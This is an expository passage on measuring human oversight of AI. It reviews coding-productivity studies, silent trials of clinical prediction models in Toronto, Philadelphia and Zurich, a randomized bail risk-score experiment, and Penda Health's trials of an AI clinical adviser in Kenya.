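One alternative to a trial is to compare AI-assisted work with the work people still do by themselves. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares 487 AI-assisted coding sessions with 1,874 others, and 22 developers contributed to both sets. The paper states that developers chose which work to delegate, and that more data would not solve this problem. The same kind of selection damaged METR's trial, but METR still randomly assigned the remaining tasks to be done with or without AI, and this comparison has no random assignment.

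Another option is to observe only AI-assisted work and estimate how long it would have taken without AI. Amy Deng at METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven technical staff there produced in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same result without AI. Deng divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, which she measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x for one person to about 13x for another.

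Only the denominator of that ratio is measured. Deng checked the model's estimates against 34 human estimates and found them usually within a factor of two or three, and more often too high than too low. She treats the results as a soft upper bound on the true gain, partly because of task substitution. In a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member, work that the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without the agent. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done.

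The person with the largest saving also averaged more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. Developers in METR's trials did one task at a time, so the trials may have missed gains from this way of working. But running several agents leaves less attention for each, and neither the trials nor the transcripts show how many errors get through as a result.

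Deng's method has another weakness as evidence about oversight. She instructs the model to treat a request as successful if the user moves on without complaint, but a user who has overlooked a bug will do the same. Careless checking can therefore increase the measured saving in two ways, because the faulty code counts as finished work and the user spent less time reviewing it.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, adapted this approach to pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex repository. It used three language models to estimate how long each change would have taken without AI, then added up the estimates by day for each of 41 core contributors. The total exceeded 24 hours on 2% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8% a year later. The earlier figure represents only two days out of 101, and for the median pull request the highest of the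 three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

Epoch AI regards its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The figures are of little use for measuring oversight because the models had to treat all merged code as successful, so a merged bug adds to an engineer's estimated output just as working code does.

Thomas Kwa, also at METR, estimated the overall gain from AI using only the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If AI speeds up only coding, a standard economic model gives an overall gain of M^β, where M is the factor by which code output increased and β is the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is about 2.8x. Kwa's central estimate is about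 2.5x, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

The calculation treats a line of new code as worth as much as a line of old code. Kwa concedes that AI may write wordier code, and that people who produce code very quickly may no longer have time to read it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release proportionally more software. The amount of code is therefore a poor measure of its value, and an even worse measure of how carefully anyone checked it.

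Researchers can also survey workers, as METR did with 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, publishing the results in May. The median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed. Three questions about the value of their work gave lower medians, between 1.4x and 2x, as expected under task substitution. Selection is still a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The survey also asked how respondents review AI output and what permissions they give to AI systems, but METR has not yet analyzed those answers.

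### Fixed tasks and whole developers

Another solution is to give everyone the same task. Participants don't choose their tasks, so they can't withhold any, and researchers can prepare an answer key in advance, which helps a lot in measuring oversight. But the code is usually unfamiliar to participants, and they may check it less well than their own. People who refuse to work without AI can still decline to join.

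METR has since tried a version of this in a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. Nobody had to give up AI, which probably made recruitment easier, but the result shows only how much better one model is than another.

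METR could also randomize by developer instead of by task, so that each developer uses AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. Those assigned to use AI could run several agents at once and change what they work on, and researchers could compare everything the two groups produced. But developers who dislike giving up AI for half of their tasks will dislike giving it up for all of them even more, so METR expects this design to worsen the selection bias in which developers take part.

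It would also be less precise, because tasks done by the same person tend to resemble each other. If each developer does m tasks, and ρ is the correlation between the times of two tasks by the same developer, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

With 800 tasks and 57 developers, there are about 14 tasks per developer. If the correlation between outcomes for the same developer were 0.2, the design effect would be 3.6, and the 800 tasks would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones.

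METR also suggests running shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. This might persuade people to work without AI for a few days, but it would make the trials somewhat less realistic. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, included no new comparison of work with and without AI.

METR has partly shifted to studying AI companies. Between August and October 2026, it spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study used company data, surveys and interviews, and had no comparison group working without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses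 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Unaided work as a baseline for oversight

Researchers can measure a catch rate even if everyone uses AI. But they need to know how people perform unaided to tell whether a person makes fewer mistakes with AI than without it, or whether someone abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The heart-sound experiment could show switches from a correct answer to a wrong one for half of its physicians, because they had to answer before seeing the recommendation.

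A field trial of oversight with a no-AI group would probably lose the same kinds of people and tasks as METR's second trial. Developers who refuse to work without AI are likely to be those who delegate most to it, and they hold back tasks on which it does most of the work. Checking matters most in these cases. The direction of the bias is less clear than for speed, because heavy users may have stopped reading the output closely or learned where the tool tends to fail.

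People who agree to work without AI may also be a poor baseline. Their skills may have declined after long use of AI, as Nate Rush suggested about programming speed. If so, they would make more errors unaided than they did before they started using AI.

A condition "without AI" is hard to define and enforce. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance. One pointed out that a control group always has some technology, and that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. Another expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug. The experts suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit they used AI. Restricting laptops and websites makes it harder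 for the control group to use AI, but it also makes the setting less like ordinary work.

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving everyone AI and randomizing how they check it, but such a trial could not show whether the same staff would have made fewer mistakes without AI. Organizations that want to know this should record how accurately their staff work unaided before they introduce AI, because afterwards they may find few people willing to work without it.

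## Silent trials of clinical AI

In a silent trial, an AI system runs on live cases, but the people who decide those cases cannot see its output. Many researchers call this shadow mode. The trial gives a hospital a record of how its staff work without the AI, before anyone comes to depend on it.

In a silent trial, researchers first freeze the model so that it doesn't change during the trial, then connect it to the hospital's live data. The model makes each prediction when it would in ordinary use, but the software stores the prediction where clinicians can't see it, and they treat the patient as usual. The researchers later compare the stored prediction with what happened to the patient. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a simple case at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For 1,052 admissions in the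 first half of 2024, a model predicted on arrival how long the patient would stay, and the researchers compared these hidden predictions with the actual stays.

Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a "silent deployment" in Singapore in which nurses and junior doctors made their decisions about a patient, then asked a chatbot their questions and read its answers. The answers came too late to affect that patient's care, but they could have influenced how the staff treated the next patient.

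For research on oversight, a silent trial's most useful result is the AI's error rate on the cases it would handle in practice. This rate is e in the formula for the override rate, and in laboratory studies researchers usually set it themselves. The stored outputs also show how many alerts a reviewer would have to deal with. Clinicians' decisions during the trial provide a baseline without the AI on the same patients, and unlike in METR's second trial, nobody has to give up a tool to produce it. The catch rate and the false override rate remain unknown because clinicians don't see the AI's outputs.

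### A model that flagged every kidney

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) gave an early full account of the method in *The silent trial*, based on work at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their model was for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys caused by poor drainage of urine. Some cases resolve by themselves and others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may add tests that involve radiation, needles and catheters. The model used ultrasound images from a single visit to estimate whether a kidney was obstructed, which the researchers defined as eventually needing surgery.

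The researchers measured the model's performance mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. On historical images that the researchers had held back from training, the model's AUROC was 0.90.

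From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new images from clinic visits, and the clinical team did not see its predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50. The researchers had set the threshold for a flag in advance, aiming to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. At that threshold, the model flagged all 523 kidneys in the dataset, so its sensitivity (the share of obstructed kidneys it flagged) was 100% and its specificity (the share of unobstructed kidneys it did not flag) was zero.

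The researchers suspected a change in the patients. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The historical images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85. It was 0.84 without the information on age and side, so the file format accounted for nearly all of the recovery.

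The team had tried several fixes on the same data, so the 0.85 might have overstated the model's performance. They retrained the model on both the historical and new images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.91.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, comment that the team could have saved time by comparing the two patient populations before the silent trial. That comparison would have revealed the differences in age and side, but these hardly mattered. The team would also have had to compare the files to find the real fault.

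A flag on every child would surely have made clinicians suspicious, but they could not have found this fault by looking at the flags. A partial failure would be harder to notice. If only one clinic had exported its images in the wrong format, its doctors might have seen a run of worrying results and attributed it to chance.

### Counting the flags

AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, but a reviewer has to deal with flags. Their number depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and how many kidneys of each kind there are:

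flags = sensitivity × obstructed kidneys + (1 − specificity) × unobstructed kidneys

The first silent dataset had 136 obstructed kidneys and 387 unobstructed ones. After the repair, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 32%, so the model would have flagged about 133 obstructed kidneys (0.98 × 136) and 263 unobstructed ones (0.68 × 387), or 396 in all.

| | First trial, before the repair | First trial, after the repair | Second trial |
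|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 523 | 523 | 711 |
| Obstructed | 136 | 136 | 75 |
| Flagged | 523 | 396 | 366 |
| Flagged and obstructed | 136 | 133 | 73 |
| False alarms | 387 | 263 | 293 |
| Obstructed but not flagged | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of flags that were real | 26% | 34% | 20% |

Based on the historical test, the hospital would have expected far fewer flags. Sensitivity in that test was 92% and specificity was 69%, which would mean about 245 flags on the first silent dataset, 125 of them correct. Even after the repair, reviewers would have faced about 60% more flags than expected.

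The AUROC improved between the repaired first trial and the second, but the share of flags that were real obstructions fell from 34% to 20%. Obstruction was less common in the second dataset, and AUROC doesn't account for how common a condition is. Reviewers would have had fewer flags per hundred kidneys, but a larger share of them would have been false alarms. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would miss this and think the reviewers' job had become easier.

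At the chosen threshold, the repaired model was wrong about 51% of the kidneys in the first trial and 41% in the second. Nearly all of these errors were false alarms, which the researchers accepted because a missed obstruction does more harm. A reviewer would therefore spend most of the time dismissing false alarms, and would have to avoid dismissing real ones too. The few obstructed kidneys the model missed might be harder to catch, because nothing would draw attention to them.

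The 523 "kidneys" in these counts are kidney scans, many of them from repeat visits by the same 150 patients. Counting scans is a realistic way to measure workload, since a doctor would see a new flag at each visit. But Kwong and colleagues treated the scans as independent, and repeat scans of the same patients provide less evidence about the error rate than scans of 523 separate children would.

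### Comparing a model with the staff's own warnings

A silent trial in the pediatric intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia compared a model with the staff it might assist. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the model every 30 minutes for 90 days on data from 1,005 patients to predict emergencies such as cardiac arrest or an unplanned breathing tube. The staff already had a simpler warning tool based on fixed rules, and they met in a huddle twice a day to name the patients they thought most at risk in the next shift.

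The analysis included 99 emergencies. Between one and 24 hours beforehand, the model had flagged 73% of them, the rule-based tool 39%, and staff in huddles 23%. The model produced 0.21 alerts per patient per day, and an emergency followed within the day after only 4% of those alerts, compared with 10% of the times staff named a patient in a huddle.

At that rate, a full unit of about 100 beds would have roughly 20 alerts a day, and an emergency would follow about one of them. Real warnings would be rare enough for the prevalence effect to make reviewers more likely to dismiss one.

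The comparison with the huddles probably makes the staff look worse than they were. They met only every 12 hours, considered a broader range of risks than the four emergencies in the study, and may have been watching some patients closely without naming them. The model may also have benefited from their work, because it used 335 variables about medication and 110 about laboratory results, and a doctor worried about a child will order more medication and tests. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's first signal comes before clinicians recognize the problem. A later alert might still be correct, but clinicians would learn nothing new from it.

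The model's results on old data were closer to its silent-trial results here than in Toronto. It had detected 80% of emergencies in records from 2021 and 2022, with 0.20 alerts per patient per day. In the silent trial, its detection rate was somewhat lower and its alert rate was nearly the same.

### Seventy-five silent trials and no common standard

Few silent trials provide as much information about the reviewer's job. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) identified 891 articles published since 2015, 75 of which met its criteria. According to *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, the 75 came from 16 countries.

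The large majority of these trials reported technical measures such as AUROC or the share of flags that were correct. Far fewer checked the AI's outputs against clinical ground truth, meaning the patient's actual condition as established at the hospital where the AI was running, and those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked. This limits what the trials can contribute to research on oversight, which needs a reliable record of the correct answers.

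The review also found relatively little discussion of how people would interact with the AI. Researchers can't observe this on the ward when a trial hides the output, but they can still study it away from patient care. In Toronto, clinicians, trainees and patient representatives helped design the screen that would display the predictions, and the team found that getting a prediction took under a minute on average.

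There are no formal guidelines on how to run a silent trial. An international project called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is trying to write some. In the commentary that introduced the project, published in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals can use silent trials not only to measure accuracy but also to choose the threshold for an alert, test whether the system fits into the working day, check its fairness to local patients and ask those patients what they think.

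CANAIRI was still developing its guidance in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Its leader, Melissa McCradden, said there that she would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI. Such a requirement would not help oversight much if hospitals could meet it by reporting only an AUROC. They would also need to report the number of alerts at the threshold they intend to use, and what clinicians decided without the alerts.

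### From silent running to live use

The University Hospital of Zurich tested a model silently and then used it to try to reduce missed MRI appointments. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) trained the model on appointments from 2015 to 2021. Its AUROC was 0.65 on historical data and fell to 0.61 in a 13-month silent test covering 5,882 appointments.

This was partly because the hospital's work had changed. Prostate scans made up 2% to 3% of appointments in the training period, 5% during the silent test and nearly 10% by the end of the live phase. Appointments with no recorded reason, the model's strongest predictor, became much less common. The results of a silent trial can therefore go out of date just as those of a test on old records can, although this happens later.

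During the nine-month live phase in 2023, the hospital randomly chose some of the high-risk patients for a reminder call. Of the 274 patients it called, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of the 460 it did not call. There was no sign of the benefit the hospital had hoped for, but the uncertainty is large enough to allow for a reduction or an increase of about six percentage points.

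The silent phase correctly indicated that the model would be less accurate than the historical test suggested. It could not have predicted the result of the calls, because nobody called patients during that phase. In the live phase, 42% of the patients didn't answer. Those who answered missed fewer appointments than those who didn't, but people who answer the phone may also be more likely to keep appointments.

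No one in Zurich had to judge whether the model was right about a patient, so the live phase provides no evidence about human oversight. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing human oversight, although not in live care. The system uses a language model to search cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are real with the share of real items that it flags, was 0.92 on historical notes and between 0.72 and 0.79 during three months of silent use. A perfect score is 1. The researchers calculated the two results slightly differently, and they also expected a fall because the notes and the mix of patients had changed.

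The researchers then asked 17 research staff to label 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and staff were somewhat more likely to get every label right. Their accuracy on the severity of side effects did not clearly improve. Of the 16 people the researchers could compare, eight did better with the system, six did worse and two did the same. But agreement between staff rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. We would expect this if many of them were accepting the system's labels, including the wrong ones. To check, the researchers would need to report what share of the system's wrong labels the staff caught.

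Live use shows how much can depend on clinicians' response to an AI's advice. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023) describes a trial in which clinicians followed a model's advice to start blood thinners only 25.8% of the time, and the number of clots did not fall. Clinicians can also accept harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics that made harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and in 67 of these the harmful advice ended up in the final notes. A silent trial could have counted the harmful recommendations, but not how many of them clinicians accepted.

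Researchers can also run the silent and live versions at the same time, so that changes in practice over time don't distort the comparison. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, randomly gave half of its clinicians access to an AI adviser. For the other half, the adviser ran in shadow mode and stored the alerts it would have shown. Researchers can compare what clinicians did when they saw an alert with what their colleagues did when the software hid one.

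### Outcomes that depend on treatment

To calculate an error rate, researchers need to know the right answer for each case. In Toronto, they counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on the surgeon's judgment, the family's preferences and the guidelines in force at the time. The trial would therefore record a false alarm if the model flagged a kidney that really was obstructed, but the surgeon decided to wait and the child moved away. It would also record a success if a surgeon operated unnecessarily on a kidney that the model had flagged.

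The trial also can't compare the model with the surgeons, because it uses the surgeons' decisions as the answer key and counts any disagreement as the model's error. It can measure how well the model predicts what surgeons at this hospital will do, but not whether the model would have corrected their mistakes, which is often why a hospital wants AI.

The Philadelphia trial is better in this respect because a cardiac arrest is not a clinician's decision, although inserting a breathing tube, which also counted as an emergency, is. Treatment also affects whether an arrest happens. If a nurse notices that a child is getting worse and the team prevents the arrest, the model's alert counts as false, however good the warning was. This may account for some of the 96% of alerts that were not followed by an emergency.

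Some patients have no confirmed diagnosis to check the model's output against. Joshi and colleagues give the example of models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only with an echocardiogram, which they order for a minority of patients. An error rate measured on those patients may not apply to the rest.

An independent panel can reduce the problem by reviewing each case without knowing what the model predicted or what the treating doctor chose. This takes a lot of expert time, and the panel still can't know what would have happened under a different treatment.

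The error rate is harder to measure once the model goes live. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns of feedback loops, in which actions prompted by the model change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it. A correct alert may lead a doctor to prevent the event it predicted, and then look like a false alarm. The silent phase may be the last chance to measure the error rate before the model influences those outcomes.

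### Silence when the model flags a danger

In a silent trial, a patient can come to harm even though the model gave a correct warning, because staff don't see its alerts. The Philadelphia model gave alerts before about 72 emergencies, and the staff saw none of the alerts.

A silent trial outside medicine shows how people can miss out on help while a model's predictions go unused. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year. The researchers ran it in shadow mode while officials kept allocating rental assistance as before. Over the next 12 months, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, and only 12 of the 100 received rental assistance. The researchers calculate that acting on the list would have brought help to 17 people whom the existing process missed. They planned a randomized trial to test whether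 such help works.

The usual defense of silent trials is that no one yet knows whether the model's warnings are any good. Kwong and colleagues argue that researchers have an ethical obligation to test AI where it poses minimal risk to patients, and their results support this. If the Toronto doctors had trusted the model in 2020, they might have sent every child for further tests, some of them painful. Patients in a silent trial also receive the same care they would have received without it.

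There are also practical reasons to withhold an AI's outputs during a trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in Britain's National Health Service in which researchers reviewed the AI's outputs only afterwards, using anonymized data. Hiding the outputs prevented them from misleading radiologists or delaying anyone's care. Anonymizing the data and reviewing it late may explain why nobody could warn a patient in time, but researchers choose to do both when they design a trial, so neither shows that the design was right.

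The defense is also weaker when a doctor can easily check the AI's warning. A radiologist can look at the scan if a model marks a lung nodule, but a doctor can't easily tell whether a model is right that a child might deteriorate tomorrow. In the ACR Bulletin (2023), a publication of the American College of Radiology, radiologists at Emory University discussed what to do when AI finds something unexpected. Most agreed that in ordinary care a physician should always review the finding and tell the patient if necessary. When researchers run AI over large numbers of old scans, they thought reviewing every finding might be impractical, and that the decision should depend on factors such as the AI's accuracy, the staff available, the age of the scans and whether patients are still easy to reach.

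The Emory radiologists did not discuss silent trials, which fall between the two. The AI is unproven, as it often is in research on old scans, but the scans are new and the patients may still be in the building. By the radiologists' criteria, those differences make it harder to justify ignoring a serious finding that someone could check in a minute.

Patients usually don't know that a silent trial is taking place. The Philadelphia hospital's ethics board waived informed consent. Harvard Medical School's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that researchers should at least tell patients when they use their data in an AI trial that may affect clinical decisions. A properly silent trial doesn't affect those decisions, so the argument doesn't strictly cover it. Still, when the Toronto team surveyed 44 patients and families, 68% supported the use of AI in their care, and the sizable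 minority who didn't might want to know about a trial.

As a compromise, a clinician outside the treating team could check the most serious flags as they arrive and warn the treating doctor if one is confirmed. Each warning would change the outcome the researchers were waiting to observe, so they would have to use that clinician's judgment as the correct answer for those cases. This would lose little information if the clinician can confirm the finding immediately. But for a prediction like the one in Philadelphia, the clinician would have to investigate about 25 alerts to find one that came before an emergency, and might not recognize it.

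## Trials that show AI advice on live cases at random

Researchers can have an AI make a recommendation for every live case and randomly choose whether the usual decision-maker sees it. That person then decides the case as they normally would. This lets researchers study how people respond to the AI's advice, which they can't do in a silent trial because it hides the advice on every case.

The cases with hidden advice provide a baseline without AI and show how often the person and the AI would disagree anyway. Someone who departs from 25% of an AI's recommendations may be studying each one and rejecting a quarter of them, or may never read any and happen to agree three times out of four. If they never read the advice, hiding it would not change how often they disagree.

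### A risk score at bail hearings

At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person can leave on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score meant to help with this decision, uses the person's age and criminal record to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. This system is much simpler than current AI, but the judge, like anyone overseeing AI recommendations, must decide when to depart from the recommendation.

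*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job or family. The scores use none of this information, so the judge could have good reasons to depart from them.

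Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the recommendations with the judge's decisions in 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial's total.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |
| Signature bond despite a recommendation of cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
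| Cash bail despite a recommendation of a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Judge set cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Showing the judge the score reduced disagreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the judge probably paid some attention to it. But the override rate of 24.5% would be misleading by itself, because the judge disagreed with the score more often without seeing it. The score made the judge stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at the bail rate might have concluded that the judge ignored the score.

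### Counting needless bail

More agreement with the score is an improvement only if it leads to fewer mistakes. The judge can make a mistake by giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it.

The second kind is impossible to count directly. If a defendant gets cash bail, nobody can observe what they would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can see. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still lets researchers measure the change in the number of mistakes, though not the total.

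Let B be the share of all defendants who get cash bail. Let r be the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and then commit misconduct. Researchers can count both. Let q be the share who would commit misconduct if everyone got a signature bond, which researchers can't count. Some of the people in q got a signature bond and already appear in r. The rest, q − r, got cash bail. Everyone else who got cash bail didn't need it, so the share of defendants with needless bail is

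N = B − (q − r) = B + r − q

Chance decided which cases came with a score, so q is the same in both groups apart from sampling error. It therefore cancels when we subtract one group from the other:

change in N = change in B + change in r

The same reasoning applies to detention, or to any decision that hides what would have happened otherwise. The table below uses invented numbers.

| Per 1,000 defendants (invented) | Score hidden | Score shown | Change |
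|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 300 | 260 | −40 |
| Signature bond, then misconduct | 140 | 150 | +10 |
| Needless bail, if q is 200 | 240 | 210 | −30 |
| Needless bail, if q is 260 | 180 | 150 | −30 |

The judge sets bail 40 fewer times, and ten more people commit misconduct on a signature bond. The other 30 must be people who didn't need bail, whatever the value of q. Total mistakes fall by 20, but someone who considers one act of misconduct worse than three needless bail decisions would still prefer the judge without the score.

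The counts that Imai and colleagues published allow the same calculation for the real trial. With the score hidden, 211 of 943 defendants got a signature bond and then committed a new crime. With the score shown, 202 of 948 did. This share fell by 1.1 percentage points while the use of cash bail rose by 0.4 points, so needless bail fell by about 0.7 points and total mistakes by a little under two. Total mistakes rose by a little under one point if misconduct means missing a court date, and by about two if it means a violent crime.

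These differences could easily be due to chance. For new crimes, a rough 95% confidence interval from the raw counts extends about seven percentage points on either side of the estimate. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and also found no significant change in either kind of mistake.

The method assumes that the score affects a defendant's behavior only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. This would fail if defendants behaved differently because the judge told them their scores. It would also fail if a high score led the judge to add monitoring or drug tests to a signature bond, conditions that both analyses leave out. If those conditions prevented some crimes, r would fall, and the formula would wrongly count this as a drop in needless bail.

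The definition of a mistake is also debatable. Cash bail counts as correct if the person would have missed court without it, even if they miss court anyway. People who pay bail go free, so they can still miss court, and 58 of the 238 people given cash bail in the group with hidden scores did.

### What the trial can say about the judge's overrides

The trial can show whether seeing the score changes the judge's catch rate, though it can't measure the rate itself. Suppose the score recommends cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. The judge corrects this error by setting a signature bond, and researchers can count these corrections because they see the person behave well. They don't know how many such errors the score made, but randomization makes the share of cases with these errors about equal in both groups. Dividing one group's rate of corrections by the other's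 therefore gives the ratio of the two catch rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed the two recommendations separately and again found no significant effect.

The judge in the trial did not have to follow the score, so its performance without a judge can only be estimated within bounds. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the judge. Even allowing for the unknown outcomes, always following the score would have led to more needless bail. The judge therefore protected some defendants by departing from the score, but was about as lenient without it. These interim results support keeping the judge in charge but give little reason to provide the score. In *Man and Machine*, a review of similar tools in criminal courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that they have had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions.

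### Red warnings at Penda Health

Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, ran its AI adviser in shadow mode for half of its clinicians. The adviser, AI Consult, gives feedback on decisions that clinicians have already begun to make. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit, then shows a green mark if it finds no problem or a yellow one if it has a suggestion, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then leave the plan unchanged.

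Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart and heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Clinicians can make mistakes by dismissing a warning like this one or by following a mistaken one.

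The rollout described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* ran from January to April 2025 and covered nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly divided the clinicians within each of 15 clinics. Of the clinicians in the study, 57 had access to the AI adviser and 49 did not. Physicians then graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which visits had involved AI.

After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that, by the graders' strict standard, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%.

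Penda also tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. At first it was 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the warnings, so clinicians were apparently missing or ignoring most of them. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, coached clinicians individually and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4% during the introductory month, before the coaching, and that result was compatible with no effect.

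This comparison shows that clinicians responded to the warnings, but not whether they responded well. The graders found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red warning about treatment. In the other 32%, the clinician may have been right to leave the warning unresolved. The graders also found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended with a green mark for treatment, so a clinician who relied on the adviser to find every error would miss many. Ranking people by how many warnings they clear gives them a reason to clear mistaken warnings too.

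Because the adviser reads only the notes, clinicians can also clear some warnings by writing more, and those with access to it wrote longer notes. The graders also read only the notes, so part of the apparent improvement may be in documentation rather than care. The graders often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but that should have reduced the measured difference between the groups rather than created one. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the graders.

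Two deaths during the rollout illustrate the danger of clinicians not seeing warnings. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the adviser raised several red warnings that the clinician, who was in the group without access, could not see. An infant with low oxygen died after a visit in the group with access. The adviser had recommended giving oxygen, but red warnings were not yet displaying reliably, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

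### A second trial, with experts judging the warnings

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that assessed both the warnings and the clinicians' responses. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the adviser and enrolled 9,691 patients. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate.

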